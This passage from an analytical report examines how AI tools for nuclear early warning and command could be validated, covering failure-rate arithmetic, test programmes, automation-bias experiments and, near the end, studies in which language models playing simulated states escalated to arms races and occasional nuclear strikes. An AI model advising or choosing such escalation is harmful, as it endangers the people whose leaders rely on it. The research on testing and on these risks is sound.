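### Plenty of launches, hardly any crises

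How well we can estimate those error rates depends on the tool. We can estimate them fairly well for launch classifiers, because states test missiles and launch satellites every year, and Hruby and Miller note that data exist on what a ballistic missile launch looks like to a sensor. For newer or rarely tested missiles, engineers can add simulated data based on the physics of rocket combustion. But the simulation is only as good as their knowledge of the foreign missile, and Hruby and Miller warn that synthetic data are no substitute for large amounts of real data.

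Data on failures of warning systems are much scarcer. There have been few serious failures, so developers would have to invent most of the examples they use to train a tool to recognise the next one. They can easily invent examples like the faulty computer chip that caused false warnings in 1980, but it is harder to invent examples of faults that nobody has thought of.

There is almost no data on an adversary's intent in a nuclear crisis. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that such crises are rare and depend on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. She expects a system trained on other kinds of crisis to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one. The few past cases are also misleading, because no crisis between nuclear powers has led to nuclear war.

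Messmer considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key obstacle to showing that AI is safe for nuclear decisions. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the cases a tool meets in use differ from those in its training data. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a Federation of American Scientists report on a workshop in Washington, lists distribution shift among the well-known weaknesses of AI. It affects even launch classifiers. Most recorded launches are of single missiles from familiar test sites on quiet days. In a war, dozens might rise at once from sites with no previous launches, while conventional missiles are in flight, jamming disrupts the radars and a satellite is out of action.

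A good average false-alarm rate can hide poor performance in a crisis. Suppose a tool detects every attack, but its false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent in peacetime and 5 per cent in a crisis. If 99 of every 100 test cases come from peacetime, its average rate in testing is about 0.15 per cent. When a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 100, officers who trust the peacetime rate will read an alarm as a 91 per cent chance of attack, although the true chance is 17 per cent.

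*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), on AI in defence, warns that testers can need more data than anyone can feasibly collect, which may leave them unable to test all the foreseeable conditions, let alone the unforeseen ones. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that any measure of fitness for military use has to reflect how unreliable AI models may be in novel situations. That is the right aim, but by definition nobody can draw a representative sample of such situations.

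### Three million hours without a false alarm

Even where good data exist, it takes a great many trials to rule out a rare failure. Suppose a tool passes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a record would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

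The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A tool that never failed in 300 trials could still fail as often as once in a hundred. The same rule gives the possible miss rate of three or four per cent for the Space Force's false-track filter. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the tests don't show this.

Suppose a government wants a tool that raises fewer than one false alarm per million hours, or about one every 114 years. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the tool would have to run for about three million hours, or 340 years, without a false alarm. If it raised one in that time, the test would need about 4.7 million hours in total. A hundred copies could complete the three million hours in about three and a half years, provided they met different conditions. If they all read the same satellite feed, they would provide little more evidence than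 a single copy.

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) suggests that nuclear powers could agree on a ceiling for the risk of an accidental launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Confirming by direct observation that a system meets that ceiling would take 30 million years without an accident.

Saltini and Pan propose estimating the risk by breaking an accident into steps, as engineers do for nuclear power stations. In 1986 the American regulator set a comparable target for reactors of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of operation. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI tool produces threat data with no basis in fact. An automatic check may catch the error. If it doesn't, operators may catch it by checking the original sensor data. If both fail, the false threat moves up the chain of command and staff begin to recommend strikes.

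With invented numbers, suppose the tool raises one false alarm per million hours, or about 0.009 a year. The automatic check fails once in 100 times, the operators fail once in 100, and the leader orders a launch in one of every ten cases that reach him:

0.009 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.9 in 10,000,000 per year

That is just below the ceiling. Testers can also examine some of the steps separately. Showing that operators miss no more than one error in 100 takes about 300 trials without a miss, which is a large but feasible exercise.

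Multiplying the figures in this way assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the operators rely on the same software as the automatic check, they might miss half of the errors it misses, and the result would then be about 44 in 10,000,000, far above the ceiling. Unlike a leaking valve in a reactor, an adversary may also look for the weakest step. Nobody has a good figure for the last step, because presidents know when they are in an exercise.

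Saltini and Pan concede that such methods deal poorly with human and organisational failures, and that countries may be unable to estimate the risk reliably. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a general promise of human oversight guarantees. The calculation seems useful for finding which assumption matters most, even if the final figure is not very reliable.

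### What simulation and parallel running can add

A team can simulate thousands of attacks and harmless events, break a different sensor in each, and see where a tool fails. It can also vary a single detail, such as the number of missiles, to find out what the output depends on. A failure in simulation is usually informative, but a clean record is harder to interpret, because a million simulated hours without a failure limit the tool's failure rate only in the simulated world. If the simulator's builders and the tool's trainers share a wrong belief about Chinese missiles, the simulation won't expose the error.

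A simulation of a whole crisis is much further from reality. Shanahan writes that no current model can capture the entire nuclear command enterprise during a real crisis, and he considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, errors accumulate from one stage to the next when several AI tools feed one another, which is one reason to test connected tools together. Three tools in sequence that each handle 95 per cent of cases correctly could together get only about 86 per cent right, if their errors are independent and no later tool corrects an earlier one.

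Parallel running means feeding a tool live data alongside the existing system while nobody acts on its output. It exposes the tool to real noise, outages and odd events that scenario writers would not think of. In 2023 the Space Force reported about 78,000 potential missile events a year, of which perhaps 65 are real. With so many false events, parallel running would soon show how well the tool handles them. Measuring how often it misses real ones would take longer. Even if the tool caught every real event for a year, its miss rate could still be close to 5 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 per cent would take between four and five years.

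The result would also apply only to the software tested, in years like those of the test. A war would be unlike those years, so parallel running gives little evidence of how the software would perform in one.

### A validation programme

No single test can validate such a tool, but several together could reveal a good deal. Suppose the Pentagon wanted to validate a tool that combines satellite and radar data with intelligence reports into a picture of the crisis for the officer who assesses whether an attack is under way.

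The testers would first have to specify how the tool will be used: which officer will use it, for which decision, with which sources, how many minutes the officer will have, and what the officer will do if the tool is unavailable. McDonnell and colleagues list a poor match between tool and task as one of the technical ways AI could increase nuclear risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, calls models "spiky" if they are very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A good result at merging radar tracks is therefore no evidence that the tool can summarise intelligence. The testers should also set the pass marks before anyone has a result to defend.

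Testers could then replay the false alarms of the Cold War. If enough of the original records survive, they can feed them to the tool minute by minute and measure how soon it shows that the sensor data don't match the missile count. But these cases are famous, and a language model's training data will include accounts of them, so testers would need to change the dates, places and numbers until a model could no longer recognise a case. Because every case was a false alarm, they would also need to mix in real missile tests and alter some details so that the right answer is sometimes the opposite one.

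The next step would be to test the tool in simulated crises written by people who did not build it. Some should end in an attack, and others should look like an attack for days but end without one. The tool should lose a satellite's data halfway through, or receive two contradictory reports. A useful result would be a list of the conditions that make the tool's picture of the crisis unreliable, since an average score over all the scenarios would hide them.

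In hostile testing, a team tries to defeat the tool. Hruby and Miller want rigorous tests against corrupted training data and misleading inputs before anyone deploys AI in a nuclear-weapon system. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes observing how both the system and its operators behave under simulated attack. Including the operators seems wise, because they may be the easier target. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for NTI and concluded that AI and commercial data make it easier to identify, deceive or harass the people responsible for nuclear forces. A red team might therefore target an officer instead of the software, for example by sending him a convincing forged message from his commander.

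To check calibration, testers group the tool's statements by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. This method fails for rare events. Testers need several hundred forecasts with known outcomes to tell whether an event given a 2 per cent chance really has a 4 per cent chance, and nobody will ever have that many for nuclear strikes. They could check the tool on ordinary questions instead, such as whether a missile brigade will be back in its barracks by Friday, but good calibration there may not carry over to questions about war.

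The most informative step is probably a trial of people and tool together. The testers assign crews at random to work with or without the tool, give them the same simulated alarms, and compare their decisions. The tool must be wrong in some runs so that the trial can show whether the crews notice. The Federation's memo recommends conditions as close to real use as possible, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. If crews without the tool misjudge 20 per cent of the alarms and crews with it misjudge 10 per cent, about 200 runs in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Testing the software alone would not be enough, because human operators don't always prevent mistakes. Messmer recalls that the American Patriot air defence system had human operators when it shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003.

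Every update makes part of this evidence outdated. A retrained model may correct one error and introduce another. A new sensor or a new foreign missile can also make evidence outdated, even if the software hasn't changed. A commercial language model may change every few months, so a nuclear command that used one would have to freeze a version and accept that it will fall behind. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that validation standards must change over time too. Nuclear power stations offer an example to follow, since their operators repeat a full safety review at intervals as well as after changes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to those reviews.

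The last step is to limit the tool to the uses and conditions in which it has passed testing. Outside them, the display should go blank or show a plain warning, and staff should return to the raw data. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists worried that a tool introduced for a supporting task might gradually take on more sensitive ones. They would require a new review, new tests and new authorisation each time its use expanded. Otherwise, a launch classifier could become an input to a forecast of intent without anyone deciding that it should.

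### Who has proposed what

In 2021 Hruby and Miller wrote that test protocols for AI in early warning did not exist. They called for new ones, along with a framework for evaluating risk and methods to make a tool fail safely. They also proposed watching how AI performs in less dangerous military work, such as defending ordinary networks against hackers, before using it in nuclear command. This is sensible for cybersecurity, where the task is similar in both settings, but it helps less with a tool that assesses an adversary's intentions, because that task has no low-risk version.

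Little seemed to have changed by February 2025, when the Federation of American Scientists held a workshop for thirty specialists, some of them from the executive branch and Congress. None knew of any process or metrics for assessing proposals to use more AI in nuclear command. The workshop was unclassified, so a secret process may exist, though it would be odd if people who work on nuclear policy in the government and Congress had never heard of it. A secret process also couldn't reassure other countries.

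The Federation also recommends that, before adopting AI, officials ask whether a change of doctrine, a reorganisation or simpler technology could achieve the same benefit with less risk. An AI tool to spot garbled messages, for example, would have to do better than the ordinary error check that NORAD added after June 1980.

The Federation's 2026 report recommends a testing regime specific to nuclear uses. It would cover reliability, false alarms, hostile manipulation, cybersecurity, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and how well people and machines perform together. This is close to the programme described above. The earlier memo proposes that five defence and energy bodies write a common framework, which the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply together with Strategic Command. Strategic Command knows best what its officers need, but it would also be the customer, and it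 has said publicly that it wants AI to speed up decisions. An independent tester with the power to reject a tool would be more credible.

NTI's later study puts less weight on testing. Shaw and colleagues list greater confidence in warning as one of the opportunities AI offers, and recommend that Congress create a national commission on innovation in nuclear security. They also report a concern among NTI's advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because technology can corrupt the information the human relies on. A commission might bring the question of validation to Congress's attention, but it would not by itself produce test results.

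The Pentagon's best-known published rules on testing are in its directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires realistic tests, including against an adversary who adapts, and new tests after software changes to confirm that safety features still work. Those requirements match several of the steps above. But the directive covers weapon systems, so it probably doesn't apply to software that only advises a president. Its central requirement, that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", also presupposes that the commander's information is sound.

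*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* proposes international protocols for validating AI-enabled weapons. Each government would run the tests with its own personnel and keep sensitive details secret. For nuclear advice, the paper proposes stricter rules that would either ban AI advisers or tightly constrain them. A shared protocol could show a rival that a country takes testing seriously, but the rival would have to take the results on trust.

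The Federation's and NTI's proposals do not set a pass mark. The 2026 report says only that nuclear uses are likely to need a much higher threshold than ordinary ones. Saltini and Pan offer a figure, but with no assurance that anyone can show a system meets it. Without a pass mark agreed in advance, officials under pressure to field a tool could run every test in the programme and then declare the results good enough.

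### Human staffs have not passed these tests either

Defenders of AI can reply that this is a double standard. No general or duty officer has shown that he raises fewer than one false alarm per million hours. Shanahan, who is wary of AI in nuclear command, grants that humans "are and will forever remain highly fallible". Holding software to a standard that the present system could not meet may block a tool that would make everyone safer.

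The record supports part of this reply. American officers called four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months of 1979 and 1980, or about one every 3,300 hours. The million-hour standard is about 300 times stricter than what the people and machines of the time achieved. The system has presumably improved since, but probably nobody has proved an improvement of that size. Officials vet people who work with nuclear weapons through the Personnel Reliability Program. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists meeting, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda calls the principle sound but notes that such programmes have had lapses.

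Human errors differ from software errors in ways that matter for safety. Officers at different command posts have different habits and see different screens, so one may catch what another misses, as happened in 1979, whereas every copy of a program will make the same mistake on the same input. A commander can also ask an officer why he believes missiles are coming and judge the answer, which is still difficult with most machine-learning models. And people can sometimes reason through a situation they weren't trained for, as Petrov did.

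These advantages are a matter of degree. Officers who share a doctrine, a fear or a superior also make the same mistakes as each other, as the KGB's reports to Moscow showed. If software has no worse an effect on a staff's errors than a new commander or manual, it is hard to justify demanding centuries of testing for the software and almost none for the commander or manual.

The fairest comparison is between a staff with the tool and the same staff without it, because nobody proposes to replace the staff. Randomised trials can make that comparison for launch warning and for merging reports, and a tool that clearly reduced errors there would be worth using even if nobody could prove it safe for a million hours. Trials of forecasts of intent would need scenarios with a correct answer, which the scenario writers would have to base on their own theory of the adversary, so a tool could pass by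 sharing that theory even if it were wrong.

The comparison also has to happen early. Participants in the Federation's 2025 workshop were concerned that people lose skills as they come to rely on machines. If that happens in a warning centre, crews tested without the tool after a few years will do worse than today's crews, and the tool will look better than it is. Testers could record how crews perform before the software arrives, and commanders could keep some crews in practice without it.

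## Do people defer to an AI's advice under pressure?

In a few small experiments, mostly with students and members of the public, researchers tested whether people notice when a machine gives them wrong advice. How far people followed the machine depended a good deal on what they had already seen it do, and perhaps on whether they could judge the evidence themselves.

### Errors of commission and omission

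Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An officer who sends bomber crews to their planes because a screen shows missiles that don't exist makes an error of commission. In an error of omission, an operator might overlook a real launch because the classifier marked it as false. If the investigators' account of Minab is right, the staff who expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence also made an error of omission.

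A tool that is usually right can make both errors more likely, because people check it less when they rarely find mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool errs in 50 of every 1,000 alerts, and that operators check nine alerts in ten and catch every error in the alerts they check. Five errors get through. A more accurate tool errs in only 10 of every 1,000 alerts, but operators who have learned to trust it check only two in ten, so eight errors get through. If they still checked six in ten, only four would get through. Whether the more accurate tool reduces uncaught errors therefore depends on how much checking declines.

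Most of the evidence comes from outside nuclear command. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Accurate tools may still do less harm overall, because they give people fewer wrong answers to follow. But a nuclear warning tool would have to be extremely accurate before anyone adopted it, so its users would get very little practice catching its mistakes.

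### One false warning after four good ones

An undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a position much like Petrov's. Each participant read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 early-warning indicators for each. They had 105 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and to decide whether to strike first.

One group had only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model specially trained in military matters, but the experimenter controlled what it showed. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In one of the two AI groups, the assessments proved correct every time, while in the other, the AI once reported a very high risk in a plainly quiet situation.

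In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI estimated a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first. Of the people who had seen only reliable advice, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail. This first group also gave higher estimates of the danger, so they were not simply following advice they disbelieved.

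The groups were small. The percentages fit 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44. By a rough calculation, the true difference between the reliable-AI group and the group without AI could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. The experiment is decent evidence that the advice had an effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

These participants had some reason to trust the machine, since it had been right all four times and they had under two minutes. But a tool that erred in half of all cases would still get four in a row right about one time in sixteen. And even if the 67 per cent was exactly right, there was a one in three chance that they were starting a nuclear war with a country that was not about to attack.

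The thesis had no comparison group that received the same advice from a human. People might have followed a general with a good record just as readily, so the results don't show whether they deferred because the advice came from a machine. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. People might also examine the evidence much harder in a real crisis than in a survey. But an officer might have had years of good experience with the tool instead of four rounds, and it might draw on thousands of indicators he couldn't read himself, both of which could make him defer more. It is hard to say which of these differences would matter more.

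### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested future military officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point to take part, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had some university education.

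Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters varied at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described its source as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.

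The paper reports several rates, which measure different things.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice from an AI or a human (mean switching rate) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong, in easier rounds, after adjusting for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
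| Did not change their answer when the AI was right, as a share of easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful measure of automation bias because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and excludes the harder rounds, in which one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden and nobody could have checked the advice. On this measure, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to make a mistake by following the AI. The switching rates in the first row are less certain because the paper's summary statistics give figures about twice as high, though cadets still switch less (14 per cent, against 23 per cent for civilians).

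Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but concede that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores and other factors. But practice had no time limit, so the scores may not show who could still recognise an aircraft in a few seconds. The civilians also took part three years before the cadets, when chatbots were not yet in common use.

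The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because the only people who received no advice also had no chance to revise their answers. It also did not count cases in which wrong advice confirmed a wrong first answer. Such cases could matter a great deal in a nuclear crisis, because wrong advice would make an officer who already mistakenly suspects an attack more certain.

### A little knowledge of AI

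The civilians came from a larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Horowitz and Kahn gave each participant a combined score for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores changed their answers in response to AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with somewhat higher scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest.

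People who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, while those who know a little overestimate their understanding of it, a pattern Horowitz and Kahn compare to the Dunning-Kruger effect. If they are right, giving a president's advisers a short briefing on AI could be worse than giving them none.

This curve is weak evidence that teaching people about AI would improve their judgement. It shows how often people changed their answers, including when the AI was right, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. There is also little data at the top of the index, because only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. And Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI rather than teaching anyone about it, so they can't show what a course would do. The West Point cadets, who knew much more about AI on average than the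 civilians, fit the downward part of the curve, but they differed from the civilians in many other ways.

### Ignoring a machine that is right

People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when they should have followed it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

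Their account is a single sentence, and it doesn't make clear what "identified" means. If Aegis reported the aircraft to the crew as an airliner, they overruled good advice. If it only displayed accurate data from which they should have worked this out, they misread their instruments. Better training in when to trust a machine might prevent the first mistake, while a clearer display would do more to prevent the second. Either way, the machine had better information than the crew used, so the case usefully balances the story of Petrov, who was right to distrust a machine's warning.

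The rate of aversion reported in the experiment with cadets, about 45 per cent in both groups, is probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at AI advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But their totals match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, which would include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the cadets would have rejected 229 of some 258 correct recommendations, or nearly nine in ten. It is more likely that most of them had already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change.

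It is unclear whether officers are more likely to trust a machine too much or too little. In nuclear warning, the danger of trusting it too little is that crews who have seen hundreds of false tracks will ignore a real one, as Harold Brown feared in 1980. A government could easily increase this danger by training its officers only to be suspicious of the machine.

### With minutes to decide

The aircraft experiments offer limited evidence about pressure, partly because nobody in them was afraid of dying. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But people had less information in those rounds, so relying more on advice was reasonable. The harder rounds also always came last, so some participants may just have been tired.

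A virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit comes closer to that fear. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute designed it. The participant plays the president, learns of an incoming nuclear strike and has minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the attack destroys American land-based missiles. Weiner and Kütt recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington in late 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project.

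Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, based on an interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of participants chose to launch even when the simulation warned them of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. In a summary published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers write that the results call into question whether any president would decide as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes. Weiner and Kütt have since deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a data archive (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025), which should help others check the findings.

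The simulation had no AI adviser, as far as its published descriptions show, so it can't show whether people defer to one, though it does suggest how they behave without one. Its launch rate was far higher than the 9 per cent in the thesis's group without AI. The difference makes sense, because people in the simulation were told that missiles were on their way, whereas those in the thesis saw fairly harmless indicators and would have had to start the war themselves. The comparison suggests that the situation presented to a leader could matter at least as much as who or what advises him. If a tool's summary of a crisis begins with incoming missiles, a note about uncertainty further down may come too late to affect the decision much.

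### Rank and discussion

None of these experiments varied rank, so we can only reason about its effect. A junior officer may hesitate to overrule software that his commander has approved, especially if he would have to explain himself afterwards. Procedures may also require him to follow it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault rather than any bias in the operator. The duty officer who alerted the bombers on 6 June 1980 was following such an instruction about a much simpler machine.

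A president has no superior to defer to, but he can't interpret radar data himself. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about one percentage point less likely to change their answers for each extra practice round they had got right. These people had some reason for their confidence, so the result is weak evidence about a leader who is sure of himself but has never tested his judgement. Such a leader might ignore the AI altogether or use it only when it agrees with him.

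Discussion could catch errors that individuals miss, provided that people form their views separately. Suppose each of five advisers has a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) of following a false warning. The group would follow it about 16 per cent of the time if they judged independently and the majority decided, but 30 per cent of the time if everyone went along with whoever spoke first. Advisers who have all just looked at the same screen are probably closer to the second case. The experts in the Carnegie workshop did question their imaginary AI assistant closely, but they did not have to decide within minutes.

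Wargames with human players could test this better. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) proposes simple games that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times, with AI decision support for only some players. Two recent games had suitable players, but neither tested whether they defer to AI advice. In 2023, CSIS ran randomised crisis games for players with at least ten years of national security experience. It varied what they knew about a rival's AI, not the advice they received, and found no observable effect on their strategy. In the game described in the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), defence attachés from NATO countries faced an Arctic crisis in which an AI played Russia. People have quite different reasons to believe or doubt an AI when it is their opponent rather than their adviser.

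Researchers can also ask players after a game why they decided as they did, which an article in War on the Rocks describes as essential to learning from the game. This would be particularly useful for studying AI advice, because the results alone don't show whether a player launched because he trusted the software or because he already believed an attack was coming.

### Tested, confident and persuasive

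How an adviser is described can change how people treat its advice. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing (the same mean switching rate as in the table). The description made almost no difference among the comparable civilians (11.7 against 11.4 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets.

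Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence. Trusting a tested tool more is sensible, but the experimenters assigned the descriptions at random, regardless of whether the advice was right. An "extensively tested" adviser was therefore no more accurate than the other, and the cadets had no way to check the label they believed. Officers will be in the same position if the Pentagon declares a tool validated without saying what tests it had to pass, and this may mislead the most conscientious officers more than others.

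The list of options affects people's choices too. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes survey experiments by Weiner and by a group that includes the psychologist Paul Slovic. In the Slovic group's scenario, a nuclear strike on Iran would save American troops. When people could choose between no strike, a strike that killed 100,000 civilians and one that killed two million, some who would otherwise have chosen no strike picked the smaller one because it looked moderate beside the larger one. Weiner found that more people declined to launch when the list explicitly included that choice.

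These experiments did not involve AI. But an AI that left restraint off its list of options could have the same effect on a leader without persuading him of anything, even if every fact on the screen were correct.

AI can also be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating to a cause is very different from authorising a nuclear strike, and a president would have advisers who could argue back. The systems in the study were also trying to persuade people, which a decision-support tool isn't supposed to do. Still, the study makes it hard to assume that a leader would notice a weak argument that a language model had written well.

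### Do the proposed remedies work?

The most encouraging result comes from letting people see the tool fail in training. In the thesis, one bad assessment in four practice crises brought the launch rate back to about that of people without AI. This training would be easy to copy. But the failure was obvious, it came minutes before the test, and it exaggerated the danger, as the error in the test did. Officers would have to remember the lesson for years and apply it to kinds of errors they had never seen.

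The test also can't show whether practice with failures improves judgement or just makes people distrust the AI. The final warning was dubious for everyone, so a participant who had stopped listening to the AI would have done well. To tell the two apart, the experiment would also need a crisis in which the indicators look mild but the AI correctly detects an attack. If people who had seen a failure ignored that warning too, the training would have replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion.

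Another common proposal is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this and some still followed wrong advice, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether it helped. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, gives the idea some support. It found that the most effective designs get users to think critically about a tool's output and verify it independently. In a warning centre, a written first judgement would also show a commander where officer and machine disagree. But it would take time, and some people might defend their first answer merely because they had written it down. The practice seems best suited to strategic warning, when analysts have hours.

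The remedy designers mention most often is displaying uncertainty, but the evidence for it is rather weak. The AI in the thesis gave a probability of 67 per cent, and nearly a third of the people who had learned to trust it launched anyway. Most participants in the Nuclear Biscuit launched despite warnings about uncertainty. Neither study compared people who saw such warnings with people who didn't, so the warnings may still have restrained some participants. Cadets did respond when told plainly that the adviser was still in testing, which suggests that telling people how far to trust the tool may work better than attaching a number to each conclusion. According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations can also make misplaced trust more likely if they are simplistic or mentally demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

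Weiner's proposal is the easiest to adopt. She wants advisers to present not launching as prominently as the other options. Software could do that every time, however tired its users were, and her survey suggests that it would change some decisions. It is also easier to defend than most attempts to influence a president, because the president always has that option.

### Can a cadet stand in for a president?

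Horowitz and Kahn justify testing the public partly on the grounds that relatively junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft. By the same reasoning, their results and those from West Point apply more to the crew of a warning centre than to a head of state. Like the participants, the crew must classify an object quickly with a machine's suggestion beside it, and there is a right answer. Even for the crew, the comparison is loose because cadets are at the start of their careers. Kahn and colleagues want to see the experiment repeated with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers.

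A president must decide how to respond to an attack that may not be real, and a list of wing shapes can't settle that decision. The experimenters also told every participant when advice came from an AI, but Shanahan warns that a leader may not know. A leader who doesn't know can neither defer to the AI nor distrust it, so any checking will depend on the officers below him. The results on ordinary crews may therefore matter more for nuclear decisions than their modest setting suggests.

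Researchers can recruit participants more senior than students. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) describes a survey experiment that included British parliamentarians and government employees from the United States and Britain. Public support made policymakers more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. The experiment did not involve AI, but it shows that politicians will take part in such studies and that information about other people's opinions can influence them. Former ministers, retired commanders and serving advisers could take part in a similar experiment using an AI tool that is sometimes wrong.

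Even a perfect sample of leaders would give only an average. If three in ten would act on a false warning, that wouldn't show whether a particular president would. Staff could learn more by watching the president in exercises that use the same tool as in a real crisis and include some unannounced errors by the tool.

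## Do language models advise escalation?

In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was trying out five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested what such models would do with no human to overrule them. They invented eight countries, gave each a history and goals, and had one model play all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, and others after an invasion or a cyberattack.

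All five models in the study escalated in some form, often suddenly and in ways the researchers found hard to predict. The countries tended to slide into arms races, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) points out that GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models. It lacked the later training in which people reward a model for helpful and harmless answers.

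Rivera's game had no human players to compare with the models. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that their responses shifted when the scenario changed. But Lamparth's game had no nuclear options. In a third 2024 study, Shrivastava and colleagues had models respond to a military crisis in their own words. Rewording the prompt changed the models' decisions, and so did running the same prompt again.

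### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in a game about nuclear weapons. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

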